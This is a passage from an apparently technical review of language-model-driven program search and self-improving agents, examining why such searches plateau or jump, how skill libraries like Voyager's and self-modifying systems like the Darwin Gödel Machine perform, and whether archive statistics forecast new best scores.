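The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 more chains with each of four wordings.

| Instruction | Mean distinct programs | Mean distinct structures |
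|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

A model that keeps the structure when asked for a small mutation is arguably just following the instruction. That explanation is less plausible for the third row, where the model was told to restructure at every step and still produced only 16 structures.

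Variety also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. These rankings are rough because each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, but reasoning increased variety in both models that the team tested with and without it.

It is less clear how much this matters for a search with an evaluator. The model in these chains saw only the current program, and programs were not selected by score. A real search usually returns to the same few good parents instead of following one chain of edits, and its prompts may include other programs. Variety is also not valuable in itself. The random edits in FunSearch's comparison were varied but did badly, and Zhang and colleagues found that the novelty of a model's candidates explained almost none of the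 variation in final scores.

The experiment does suggest that a plateau of a hundred evaluations may have tested only ten or so methods.

### When earlier programs get in the way

Most of these systems show the model some of its own earlier programs. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, argue that this can make a better program less likely. Let A* be the program the search needs, and let "history" stand for the earlier programs, comments and feedback in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

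P(A* | task, history) / P(A* | task) = P(history | task, A*) / P(history | task)

The left side is the factor by which the history changes the chance of A*. The right side compares how likely that history is given A* with how likely it is overall. The history therefore lowers the chance of A* exactly when the history is less likely given A* than it is overall.

For example, suppose the model writes A* in 2% of its direct answers. Suppose also that a mistaken idea appears in 40% of its work on the task but in only 10% of the work that leads to A*. The ratio is then 10/40, so a prompt containing the mistake cuts the chance of A* to 0.5%. The mean wait rises from 50 proposals to 200.

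The equation holds whether the history helps or hurts the search. An earlier program that contains half of A*, for example, would push the ratio above 1. The argument therefore depends on the history conflicting with good programs, which Lu and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They expect this conflict mainly in specialized fields, where the model repeats its own misunderstandings and the prompt feeds them back to it.

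The main test was chip placement, which means arranging a chip's components to keep the wiring as short as possible without overcrowding any area. The Qwen3-8B model wrote rules for changing the step size of an existing placement program. On each of 16 chips, the study compared the best of 16 direct answers with the best of 16 programs from OpenEvolve and from ShinkaEvolve, both using the same model.

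OpenEvolve did better than direct answers on seven chips and worse on nine. ShinkaEvolve did better on five and worse on eleven. If ShinkaEvolve and direct answers were equally good, a result at least that poor would still occur about 10% of the time.

The results with other models and tasks are mixed. With the small Gemma 4 model, both evolutionary systems had better average ranks than direct answers after one or four programs but worse ranks after 16, which is consistent with the history doing more harm as it grew. On four tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, OpenEvolve ranked slightly above direct answers and ShinkaEvolve tied with them.

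A comparison using GPT-5.5 supports the hypothesis more strongly because it averages 16 independent runs per chip. Direct answers beat Codex, an agent that uses the same model to revise its own code, on 12 of the 16 chips. On average, direct answers made the wiring 1.6% shorter than the placement program's hand-set parameters did, while Codex made it 9% longer. Two chips account for most of Codex's increase, including one where its wiring was 90% longer.

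The model's written reasoning shows how a mistake can persist. On one chip, OpenEvolve's programs left the components far too crowded. The model attributed the crowding to a step size that shrank too slowly, so it cut the step size by an extra 5% at every step. After 100 steps, the step size had fallen to about 0.4% of its starting value, compared with 61% under the standard schedule. The components barely moved, the crowding remained, and the next prompt again contained a program that shrank its steps too quickly.

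Lu and colleagues contrast this with a direct answer that worked, but that answer was the best of 64, and they don't report how often direct answers made the same mistake. The comparisons also change more than the history shown to the model, since OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and Codex each add their own instructions and ways of choosing what to revise. A cleaner test would remove only the earlier programs from a prompt. History can help on some tasks. On the machine-learning competitions that Gideoni and colleagues used, a method that showed the model earlier programs did better than independent sampling.

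### Code that returns after deletion

EvoTrace shows repetition in complete searches that include scores and archives. Pelleriti and colleagues compared each line that an edit added with the lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines had been deleted earlier, and they typically returned five iterations after deletion. In one run, the model changed an annealing program's cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

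The paper's main text describes the returning lines as exact copies. According to the appendix, the 30% also includes changes that affect only comments or spacing, and lines that match except for their numbers. The share of exact copies must therefore be below 30%. Bringing back a line can also be useful, because a cooling rate that failed in one program may work after the code around it has changed.

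The share of returning lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, typically by about 0.3 percentage points per iteration. Some increase is inevitable because deleted lines accumulate, and common lines of code will eventually match one of them. The rise would show that a search is increasingly repeating itself only if it were steeper than in runs whose edits came in random order.

Pelleriti and colleagues expected the repetition to increase just after a new best, as the model adjusted the code around the successful change. In 26 runs, they found no consistent increase or decrease over the next five iterations. They don't compare plateaus with periods of progress, so re-adding code could be a cause of plateaus, or the model could do it just as often while the search is improving.

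### Is the chance of escape constant or falling?

These explanations make different predictions about what happens as a plateau gets longer.

| Explanation | Chance of escape per proposal |
|---|---|
| Improvements are rare, and the parent and prompt stay the same | constant |
| The search drifts among equally good programs | varies, but with a steady long-run average |
| Some plateaus have much lower base rates than others | constant within each plateau, but falling in pooled data |
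| Repeated edits settle into a few forms | falls at first, then stays low |
| Misleading programs build up in the prompt | falls as they build up |
| The current method has reached its limit | zero, unless an edit changes the method |

The chance that a proposal improves on its parent doesn't fall just because the model repeats itself. If the model's weights and the prompt, including the parent, stay the same, every proposal comes from the same distribution. The five-hundredth proposal is then as likely to be an improvement as the first, though that chance may be tiny. With the weights fixed, the chance can fall only if the prompt changes.

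In pooled data, the chance of escaping a plateau can appear to fall over time even if it stays constant within each search. Suppose half of all plateaus have an escape chance of 1 in 20 per proposal and the other half 1 in 2,000. At the start, 52% of plateaus will end within the next 100 proposals. Among those that have already lasted 100, only about 5% will end in the next 100, because nearly all the plateaus with the higher escape chance have already ended. A falling escape rate in pooled data therefore doesn't by itself show that individual searches get more stuck over time.

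Evidence from within single runs avoids this problem, but there is little of it. In Gurkan and colleagues' chains, variety declines while the model and instruction stay the same, but the chains weren't scored, so we can't tell whether improvements also become rarer. Run 6 escaped after 437 generations without a SciPy program. This is consistent with a constant chance of escape, but a single late success can't rule out a slow decline in that chance.

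The point-spacing runs are weak evidence that the parent matters. Three of ten runs found the two-circle pattern within 512 generations, which implies a rate of about 1 in 1,400 per generation if the rate was the same for every parent. One of them found it at generation 19, and at that rate there is only about a 12% chance that any of ten runs would find it so early. The model may have been more likely to propose the pattern before an optimizer program became the parent.

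A direct test would be to send the model prompts from the beginning and end of the same plateau, many times each, and compare how often the results improve on the best score. EvoTrace contains the saved prompts needed for this, but Pelleriti and colleagues replayed only those that had produced selected new best scores. The test would need about 9,400 proposals from each end of the plateau to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 at the usual 5% significance level.

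## Do skill libraries and self-modifying agents gain abilities in jumps?

The searches described so far improve one program for one task. Agents with skill libraries and self-modifying agents carry what they have learned from task to task. An agent with a skill library stores tested pieces of code and retrieves them later, while a self-modifying agent rewrites the code that controls how it works. Some of their jumps come from how researchers count abilities, because an agent cannot complete a task that needs several skills until it has the last one.

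### How Voyager builds its library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools and other items. Its agent handles each task in five steps.

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt lists the agent's belongings, surroundings and health, along with the tasks it has completed or failed, and asks for something new that isn't too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
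2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant stored skills in its prompt.
3. The program runs in the game. Error messages and feedback, such as a note that the agent needs seven more iron ingots, go into the next prompt.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests a fix. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
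5. If the task is complete, the program enters the library under a short description of what it does. To find skills later, the system compares these descriptions with a rough plan for the new task.

Later programs can call stored ones, so a skill for crafting a pickaxe can use an earlier skill for mining wood. A language model does the check in step 4, so the library can contain mistakes or miss a success. For example, the checker sometimes didn't recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

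Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues also recorded when it first made tools of wood, stone, iron and diamond, which players normally make in that order. The table gives the average number of iterations this took over three runs. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into smaller ones.

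| Tool level | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | no run | no run |

The library made little difference to the early tools. The diamond result is also weak evidence for it. Only one run out of six succeeded, and even if the library had no effect, there would be a 50% chance that this run was one with the library. The main evidence that the library helps is the item count. Wang and colleagues report that without the library, the agent tended to plateau later in the run, when new items depend more on earlier ones.

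Other parts of the system mattered at least as much. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, from 63 to about 4, because the agent kept attempting tasks it wasn't ready for. Removing the check in step 4 cut it by 73%.

A test in a new world gives better evidence that the stored skills were useful. The agent started with no belongings and had 50 iterations to make a given item, and GPT-4 split the job into smaller goals. Voyager made all four items in every attempt, taking 18 to 21 iterations on average. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 iterations and failed once in 12 attempts. AutoGPT failed all 12 of its attempts without Voyager's library and succeeded in four of 12 with it. If the library made no difference, all four successes would occur in the attempts that used it only about 5% of the time.

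The library saves an average of about 11 iterations per item. If building it took a full run of 160 iterations, the agent would have to make about 15 such items to save as many iterations as it used to build the library.

The new-world test also casts doubt on whether the diamond plateau reflects a lack of ability. Without the library, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe, one of the four test items, in two of three attempts, after 36 iterations on average. In the exploration runs, nobody had told the agent to make diamond tools, so the long wait for them may partly reflect which tasks the curriculum proposed.

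### How steady learning produces a step

Suppose a task needs four skills and an agent learns one of them every 20 iterations. The agent fails every attempt until iteration 80, when it stores the fourth skill and can do the task. Its success rate jumps from zero, although its skill library grew at a steady rate throughout.

The wait is longer when the agent also learns skills that the task doesn't need. If it learns 20 skills in random order and the task needs a particular four, the last of the four arrives on average at position

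4 × (20 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 16.8

so the task typically stays impossible until the agent has learned about five-sixths of everything it will learn.

The step largely disappears when researchers count many tasks instead of one. Suppose each possible set of four of the 20 skills has one task that requires it. The agent can do 0.1% of these tasks after learning five skills, 4% after ten, 28% after 15 and all of them after 20. The share rises faster as the library grows, but there is no single jump.

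Voyager's progress also looks more sudden when measured by tool level than by the number of items found. The successful run took about 80 iterations to go from iron tools to diamond. At Voyager's average rate of one new item every two and a half iterations, it would have found about 32 other items in that time. The game's rules set the four tool levels, so a plot of only those levels will show jumps even if the agent is learning steadily.

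Real skills also fail sometimes, and a language model can often write a missing skill on the spot. Let *p* be the chance that a stored skill works, *q* the chance that the model successfully writes a missing one, and *j* the number of needed skills already in the library. If these chances are independent, the chance of completing the task is

P(success) = *p*^*j* × *q*^(4 − *j*)

With *p* = 0.9, the model's own ability determines whether there is a step at all.

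| Needed skills in the library | Model can't write missing skills | Model succeeds 30% of the time | Model succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 2.4% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 7.3% | 52% |
| 3 | 0% | 22% | 58% |
| 4 | 66% | 66% | 66% |

A weak model improves sharply when the library gains the fourth skill. A strong model can already do the task fairly often, so each stored skill helps only a little. Better models should therefore improve in smaller steps, but they also benefit less from the library.

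Unreliable skills can hide a jump in ability. If a task requires four stored skills and each works only half the time, adding the last one raises the success rate from zero to just 6%. Ten attempts in a row would all fail about half the time, so the new ability may seem to appear later than it did. If the agent notices each failure and can try each skill up to four times, the success rate rises to 77%. An agent could therefore make a large jump by getting better at checking its work, without learning any new skill.

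*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model for agents that rewrite themselves. An agent has *L* traits, *d* of them wrong, and solves a task only if all *k* traits that the task requires are right. The probability that they are all right is ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*. For *k* = 4, an agent solves 6% of tasks with half of its traits right, 32% with three-quarters right, and 66% with nine-tenths right. Each corrected trait therefore raises the agent's score by more than the one before.

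### Do agents reuse what they store?

A missing skill can hold an agent back only if the agent would use it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, studied two systems for mathematics and found that they almost never reused what they had stored.

LEGO-Prover turns ordinary proofs into formal ones that a computer can check. It also stores lemmas, which are small proved results that might help with later problems. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to its final solutions, and just one appeared word for word in the solutions to two problems. Searching by lemma name, to allow for rewording, raised the count to six.

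TroVE writes Python functions to answer competition mathematics questions. In a rerun on 3,201 questions, its final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting imports of standard packages. Correct answers reused two of these functions, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, a total of three times.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tested each system without reuse. When LEGO-Prover used a separate library for each problem, it solved one problem fewer than the normal version. That test had only 12 problems and two trials, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from reuse. TroVE without access to its library did better than the normal version on three of four subjects, and two of those differences were statistically significant.

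These results may reflect the tasks as much as the systems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied for reuse, and that standard Python packages already covered what the questions had in common. In Minecraft, by contrast, dozens of recipes need the same planks and sticks. Agents may also benefit from stored work without copying it, for instance by adapting an old proof.

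Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this looser kind of reuse by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared in a solution. Lemmas in the prompt influenced the solution to the current problem, but they were no more likely than lemmas the system had never retrieved to appear in the solutions to two different problems. LEGO-Prover was breaking problems into parts, which can help, but it was not building up knowledge that carried over from one problem to another.

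Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler method with no library, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. With GPT-4o and equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23%. With equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved 24%, about the same as the simpler method's 23%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on the full set of test problems, LEGO-Prover solved fewer problems than the simpler method even with equal numbers of attempts.

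TroVE's advantage had a similar explanation. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for the same model without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the plain model 15 attempts per question, as many as TroVE had, and it reached 24%. They also corrected an error in how TroVE chose its final answer, which raised its accuracy to 25%. The remaining one-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

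All three critical studies share an author, Berlot-Attwell, so they aren't independent. The TroVE tests also used a small model from 2023, which might have been too weak to recognise when an old function would help. Still, the studies are a good reason to ask what else an agent could have done with the computing its library used.

A more recent system, EvoSkill (March 2026), keeps a new skill only if it improves results on a separate set of questions. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe how one agent attempts tasks, another studies the failures and proposes a skill, and a third writes it up as a folder of instructions with optional code. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9% on questions about US Treasury documents, and from 26.6% to 38.7% on questions that require searching through unreliable sources. One skill learned on the search task, a procedure for continuing to search,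 also raised results on a different search benchmark by 5.3 points.

That transfer is a form of reuse that LEGO-Prover didn't achieve, possibly because general advice on searching applies to more tasks than a particular lemma does. But before-and-after scores can't separate the effect of the skills from that of extra attempts, which requires an equal-compute comparison like the one for TroVE. The rule for keeping skills also makes scores on the selection questions rise in steps by design, even if some skills were kept by luck.

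### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A skill library adds to what an agent can use, while a self-modifying agent can also change how it works. The idea of self-modification goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. It also keeps an archive of agents, much as FunSearch does with programs.

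The search started with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, the system picked a parent from the archive, and another language model read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement. The parent then made that change to its own code, while the language models stayed the same. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

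The rule for picking parents is much gentler than FunSearch's. If an agent solves a share α of its test tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%, if neither has children. After nine children, its weight falls to about that of the weaker agent, so the search keeps returning to agents it has tried less often.

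The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three restricted versions.

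| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

An archive is useful partly because it lets the search return to its best agent after a bad change. This alone raised the SWE-bench score from 23.0% to 39.7%, which is more than half of the archive's total benefit. The other ten points came from also building on agents that weren't the best at the time.

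Twice in the winning lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, a new agent scored lower than its parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both agents. One or both of these dips may be noise, since the system tested most agents on no more than 60 tasks. If every task were an independent draw, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about six points. The real error is probably smaller because the agents faced the same tasks, but small dips and jumps on the curve are still weak evidence of a change in ability.

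When the starting agent made all the changes, the score rose early in the run and then levelled off, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving themselves. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in this version. But chance also produces early gains followed by a plateau, and the versions had different budgets. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000. The comparison has the same weakness as the early tests of LEGO-Prover, because it matches the number of iterations but not the amount of computing.

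The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view and replace parts of a file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a language model pick the best one. Some of the higher score comes from the extra work of making several attempts per task.

Most of these improvements carried over to other tests, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one point when run with either of two Claude models.

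### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine rates an agent mainly by its own score, but an agent that codes well may not produce good successors. KAUST's Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent and all its descendants to choose which agent to modify next (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

For example, suppose an agent solved 3 of 10 tasks, but its descendants solved 40 of 60. Their pooled score is 43 of 70, or 61%, so the agent ranks slightly ahead of a childless agent that solved 6 of 10. The system draws a random number for each agent from a range that narrows as evidence accumulates, so the childless agent still has a fair chance of being chosen as a parent. A weak ancestor can therefore remain a likely parent as long as its descendants do well.

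Liu and colleagues' system keeps this rule but changes what the agent is given when it rewrites itself. Instead of the record of one failure, the agent may get two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt alongside one by an agent from another lineage. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both systems started at 68.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and the new system 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and the new system rose from 50.8% to 93.2%.

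A restricted version of the new system, without comparisons between lineages, scored 74.6% on Polyglot. This was below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which compares neither lineages nor an agent's own attempts. Either comparing an agent's own attempts lowers the score by itself, or a difference of about three points can easily come from luck.

The progress curves in *Mendel Gödel Machine* are averages over simulated runs, so they can't show whether a real run would advance in jumps. Jumps would also be hard to detect in actual runs, because 200 single-task tests spread over about 25 agents is only about eight tests per agent.

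A new language model can evidently raise an agent's score more than a whole run of self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 iterations to bring an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, while a simple agent with the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B started at 68.3%, though the task sets differ somewhat.

Other successors share more information between agents or change the agents more often. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), groups of agents pool their experience and working agents help repair broken ones, so the search recovers from serious bugs in fewer iterations. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

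*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. On Polyglot this made little difference. The score on the search tasks rose from 14% to a median of 34% over five runs, compared with 38% for the original system.

One of their other tests, predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, shows a clear case of a jump that comes from scoring. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and the best agents later reached a median of 0.71. Judging by notes that one agent kept during its run, about half of the papers it practised on had been accepted. If the test papers were similar, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise could come from fixing the format.

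The format problem also affects the comparisons. Without an archive, the median score on this task was zero, so at least three of the five runs scored nothing. But the confidence interval reached 0.56, so at least one run did reasonably well. Part of the difference may come from whether a run got past the format problem, so the median may make the archive look more important than it is.

A robotics task had a more meaningful plateau. Agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. They practised writing them for walking, then had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Many agents taught it to stand tall, which is a dead end because jumping gets the body higher. The original system with hand-made adjustments had a median of 0.348, the same score as a standard reward function, and the best runs of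 two restricted versions seem to have stopped at that value too. The full system nearly always found jumping, but its median was 0.372, only 0.024 higher despite the complete change in behaviour.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent's improvement procedure was useful on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, kept their improvement procedures fixed, and allowed 50 iterations.

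| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the code that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the improvement procedure | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This experiment gives much stronger evidence of reuse than LEGO-Prover's lemma counts because it separates the procedure from the rest of the agent. The evolved procedures had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had and hadn't worked. Part of the gain again came from the answer format, since the starting agent also scored zero on this task.

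The advantage had almost disappeared by the end of a longer run. When the agents could keep changing their improvement procedures for 200 iterations, those that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those with the inherited code reached 0.64, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

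## Do archive statistics forecast the next jump?

Suppose a search has made 100 evaluations and hasn't found a new best in the last 40. Someone running it might want to forecast whether a new best will come soon, how large the improvement will be, or what the final score will be. A statistic can help with one of these forecasts but not the others. For example, the number of evaluations so far is a fair guide to the chance of a new best, but it gives the same forecast for every run of the same length.

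Most research on the timing of new best scores looks for patterns in finished runs. Several teams have also measured how well early scores predict final ones, and one researcher recorded forecasts before the runs began. Studies that directly test forecasts of the next gain's size are hard to find.

### How often stalled runs escape

In *ROAR*, Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026) pooled 928 runs from several researchers into one database. The runs contain 48,210 candidate programs and span seven problems, 14 language models and six search methods. Three puzzles supply 914 of the runs. Two of these are polyomino packing, which is covering as much of a grid as possible with pieces made of joined squares, and a two-dimensional knapsack problem, which is packing items into a rectangle to maximize their total value within a weight limit. The analysis of stalls covers these two puzzles, plus three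 runs that tuned code for a graphics processor. It leaves out the third puzzle, which has 290 runs.

The team compared the stalls with the "rule of three", a rule of thumb from statistics. Suppose every iteration has the same chance *p* of producing a new best, whatever happened before. A stall of *k* iterations then has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. A value of *p* that would make the stall less than 5% likely is implausible, so the largest plausible value satisfies

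(1 − *p*)^*k* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*k*

At that value, the chance of a new best within the next *k*/3 iterations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*/3) = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

for a stall of any length. After 30 iterations without progress, the rule therefore allows at most a 63% chance of a new best in the next ten. This is a ceiling, not a forecast, since the true *p* could be far smaller or even zero.

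Lin and colleagues then measured the escape rate, the share of stalls that had lasted *k* iterations and ended within the next *k*/3 iterations, for *k* from 5 to 50. The rates were typically under 15% and fell to around 4% after long stalls. They were 4–9% on the knapsack problem and 13–14% on polyomino packing. The rate reached 40% on the graphics code after stalls of 30 or more iterations, but this result means little with only three runs.

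These rates are far below 63%, but so would be the rates of almost any search. Comparing them with chance is a stricter test. If draws are independent, the chance of a new best in the next *m* evaluations after *t* evaluations is *m*/(*t* + *m*). Lin and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the figures in the table come from applying the formula to their windows, not from their paper.

| Length of stall | Window | Stall began at evaluation 1 | At evaluation 10 | At evaluation 20 |
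|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 17% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| 50 | 16 | 24% | 21% | 19% |

After short stalls, the real searches escaped about as often as independent draws would. After the longest stalls, independent draws would escape roughly 20% of the time, about five times the lowest rate observed in the real searches.

Searches getting stuck would produce that gap, but so would runs that have already reached the highest possible score. Those runs can't escape a stall, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them. They were also common. In four of the 17 combinations of problem, model and search method with enough runs for a later experiment, every run finished at or within a point of the maximum. If 70% of long-stalled runs were at the maximum and the rest escaped 15% of the time, the overall escape rate would be 4.5%. The longest stalls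 also come from a minority of runs. A stall of 50 iterations plus its window takes at least 66 iterations, and the average run has about 52 candidates.

The escape rate in pooled data can fall just because the easy plateaus end first. To allow for this, the team fitted a regression that gives each run its own baseline chance of escape. Every ten further stalled iterations multiplied the odds of escape by 0.91 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.96). At that rate, 40 more stalled iterations would lower a 10% chance only to about 7%. But the window for counting an escape grows from 3 iterations to 16 over that range. If the regression uses these windows, as it appears to, the chance per iteration falls by a factor of about 7.5, whereas independent draws would reduce it by a factor of about 5 at most.

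A separate baseline for each run doesn't remove differences between plateaus within a run. Long stalls tend to come late, when the best score is hard to beat or already at its maximum. A run's escape rate can therefore fall even if the chance of escape stays constant within each plateau. The regression shows that a longer stall is associated with a lower chance of escape, but it doesn't identify the cause.

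Lin and colleagues expected low escape rates because these searches keep feeding their own history back to the model. But in their comparison of search methods, the escape rates of best-of-N, which in its usual form doesn't build on earlier programs, weren't clearly different from those of the evolutionary methods. That result fits their explanation poorly.

### Which prompts came before a new best?

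The archive also determines which earlier programs go into the prompt. Lin and colleagues compared prompts that led to a new best with prompts that didn't, again with a separate baseline for each run. The table shows the change in the log-odds of a new best for a one-standard-deviation increase in each prompt property.

| Property of the earlier programs shown | Knapsack | Polyomino packing |
|---|---|---|
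| Share scoring above the parent | −0.1 | +0.09 |
| Share scoring below the parent | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Variety of scores | −0.2 | +0.09 |

These effects are small. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a new best, a change of +0.15 raises it to 5.8%, and −0.2 lowers it to 4.1%. Two of the three effects also change sign between the problems, so a rule about score variety learned on one problem would be wrong on the other. The signs also differed between some combinations of model and search method on the same problem.

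Only the share of programs in the prompt that were weaker than the parent had the same sign on both puzzles, and this may have more to do with the parent than with the examples. A stronger parent outscores more of the other programs in the prompt, and its children need less improvement to set a new best.

### Novelty and the next generation

Zhang and colleagues, who compared 15 language models as optimizers, tested whether the state of a search in one generation predicts new bests in the next. They used two main measures. Novelty is the distance from a candidate to the most similar earlier one. Spatial entropy describes how widely a generation's candidates are spread. To calculate it, the team placed all candidates on a map where similar ones lie close together, and gave each point *i* a density

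*g_i* = Σ_j K(*x_i*, *x_j*)

where K is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. Dividing each density by the total gives shares *q_i*, and the entropy is

H = −Σ_i *q_i* ln *q_i*

The printed formula does not specify which points *i* covers. The results below make sense only if it covers a fixed set of points across the whole map, so that entropy is low for a tight cluster and high for a wide spread. If *i* covered only the ten candidates of one generation, ten identical candidates would have equal densities, and so would ten widely scattered ones. Both would then get the highest possible entropy, ln 10.

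The regression used 3,451 generations and allowed for differences between tasks and models. Let *h* be the spatial entropy, in standard deviations above its average. One standard deviation more novelty then changed the expected rate of new bests in the next generation by

0.016 − 0.051*h*

standard deviations. In a concentrated generation (*h* = −1) extra novelty raised the rate by 0.067, and in a scattered one (*h* = +1) it lowered it by 0.035. Novelty had no detectable effect at average entropy.

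This is probably because a new idea helps most when it keeps what already works. When candidates cluster around good solutions, an unusual one is probably still a variation on something good, but when they are scattered, it may be far from anything good, and beating the record from there takes much more luck. This fits the team's main finding that strong optimizers make frequent small improvements. But the regression gives each model a single baseline across all tasks, so it doesn't adjust for a model suiting some tasks better than others. A model that suits a task may both concentrate its search and find more new bests, without one causing the other.

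Even if the effect is real, it's a poor basis for a forecast. The combination of novelty and entropy accounts for roughly 0.3% of the variation in the next generation's rate of new bests. The generation number is a better predictor, accounting for nearly 4%. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the current state of a search a weak predictor of what comes next.

They also found that new bests were less common after generations whose good solutions were spread over several regions. That seems to count against islands and other ways of keeping variety, but the runs lasted only 30 generations, and variety might help later than that.

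Neither these effects nor those of prompt contents were tested on data left out of the fitting. A fair test would fit the regression on all problems but one, predict new bests on the remaining problem, and check whether the predictions beat *m*/(*t* + *m*). Both teams have released their records, so this needs no new runs. Forecasting jumps would be harder because there are fewer of them to learn from. *Relay, Don't Route* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of seven new bests in runs of 100 generations, and only one or two of those are likely to stand out as jumps.

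### Identical runs with different endings

Runs that start out identical can finish with very different scores, which makes the final score harder to forecast. Lin and colleagues looked at 24 combinations of problem, model and search method, with at least ten runs each, and classified 12 as having final scores in more than one cluster. On the knapsack problem, most runs finished either near 0 or at 99 and above. On polyomino packing, final scores were spread between 0 and about 82.

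The test used the bimodality coefficient,

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

and counted a set of scores as clustered if BC was clearly above 5/9, its value for evenly spread scores. The coefficient doesn't show how large the clusters are. If scores take only two values, BC is exactly 1 even when 17 runs succeed and one fails. A strongly lopsided distribution with a single peak can also exceed 5/9. The knapsack clusters are plain from the scores themselves, but the polyomino result is less certain.

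When final scores fall into two clusters, their average is a misleading forecast. If half of the runs end at 0 and half at 100, a forecast of 50 is wrong for every run. The useful forecast is the probability that a run ends in the upper cluster. How much a run gains by escaping also depends on its cluster. A knapsack run that escapes from 0 will probably gain about 99 points, while a run at 99 can gain at most one, but the escape rate counts both equally.

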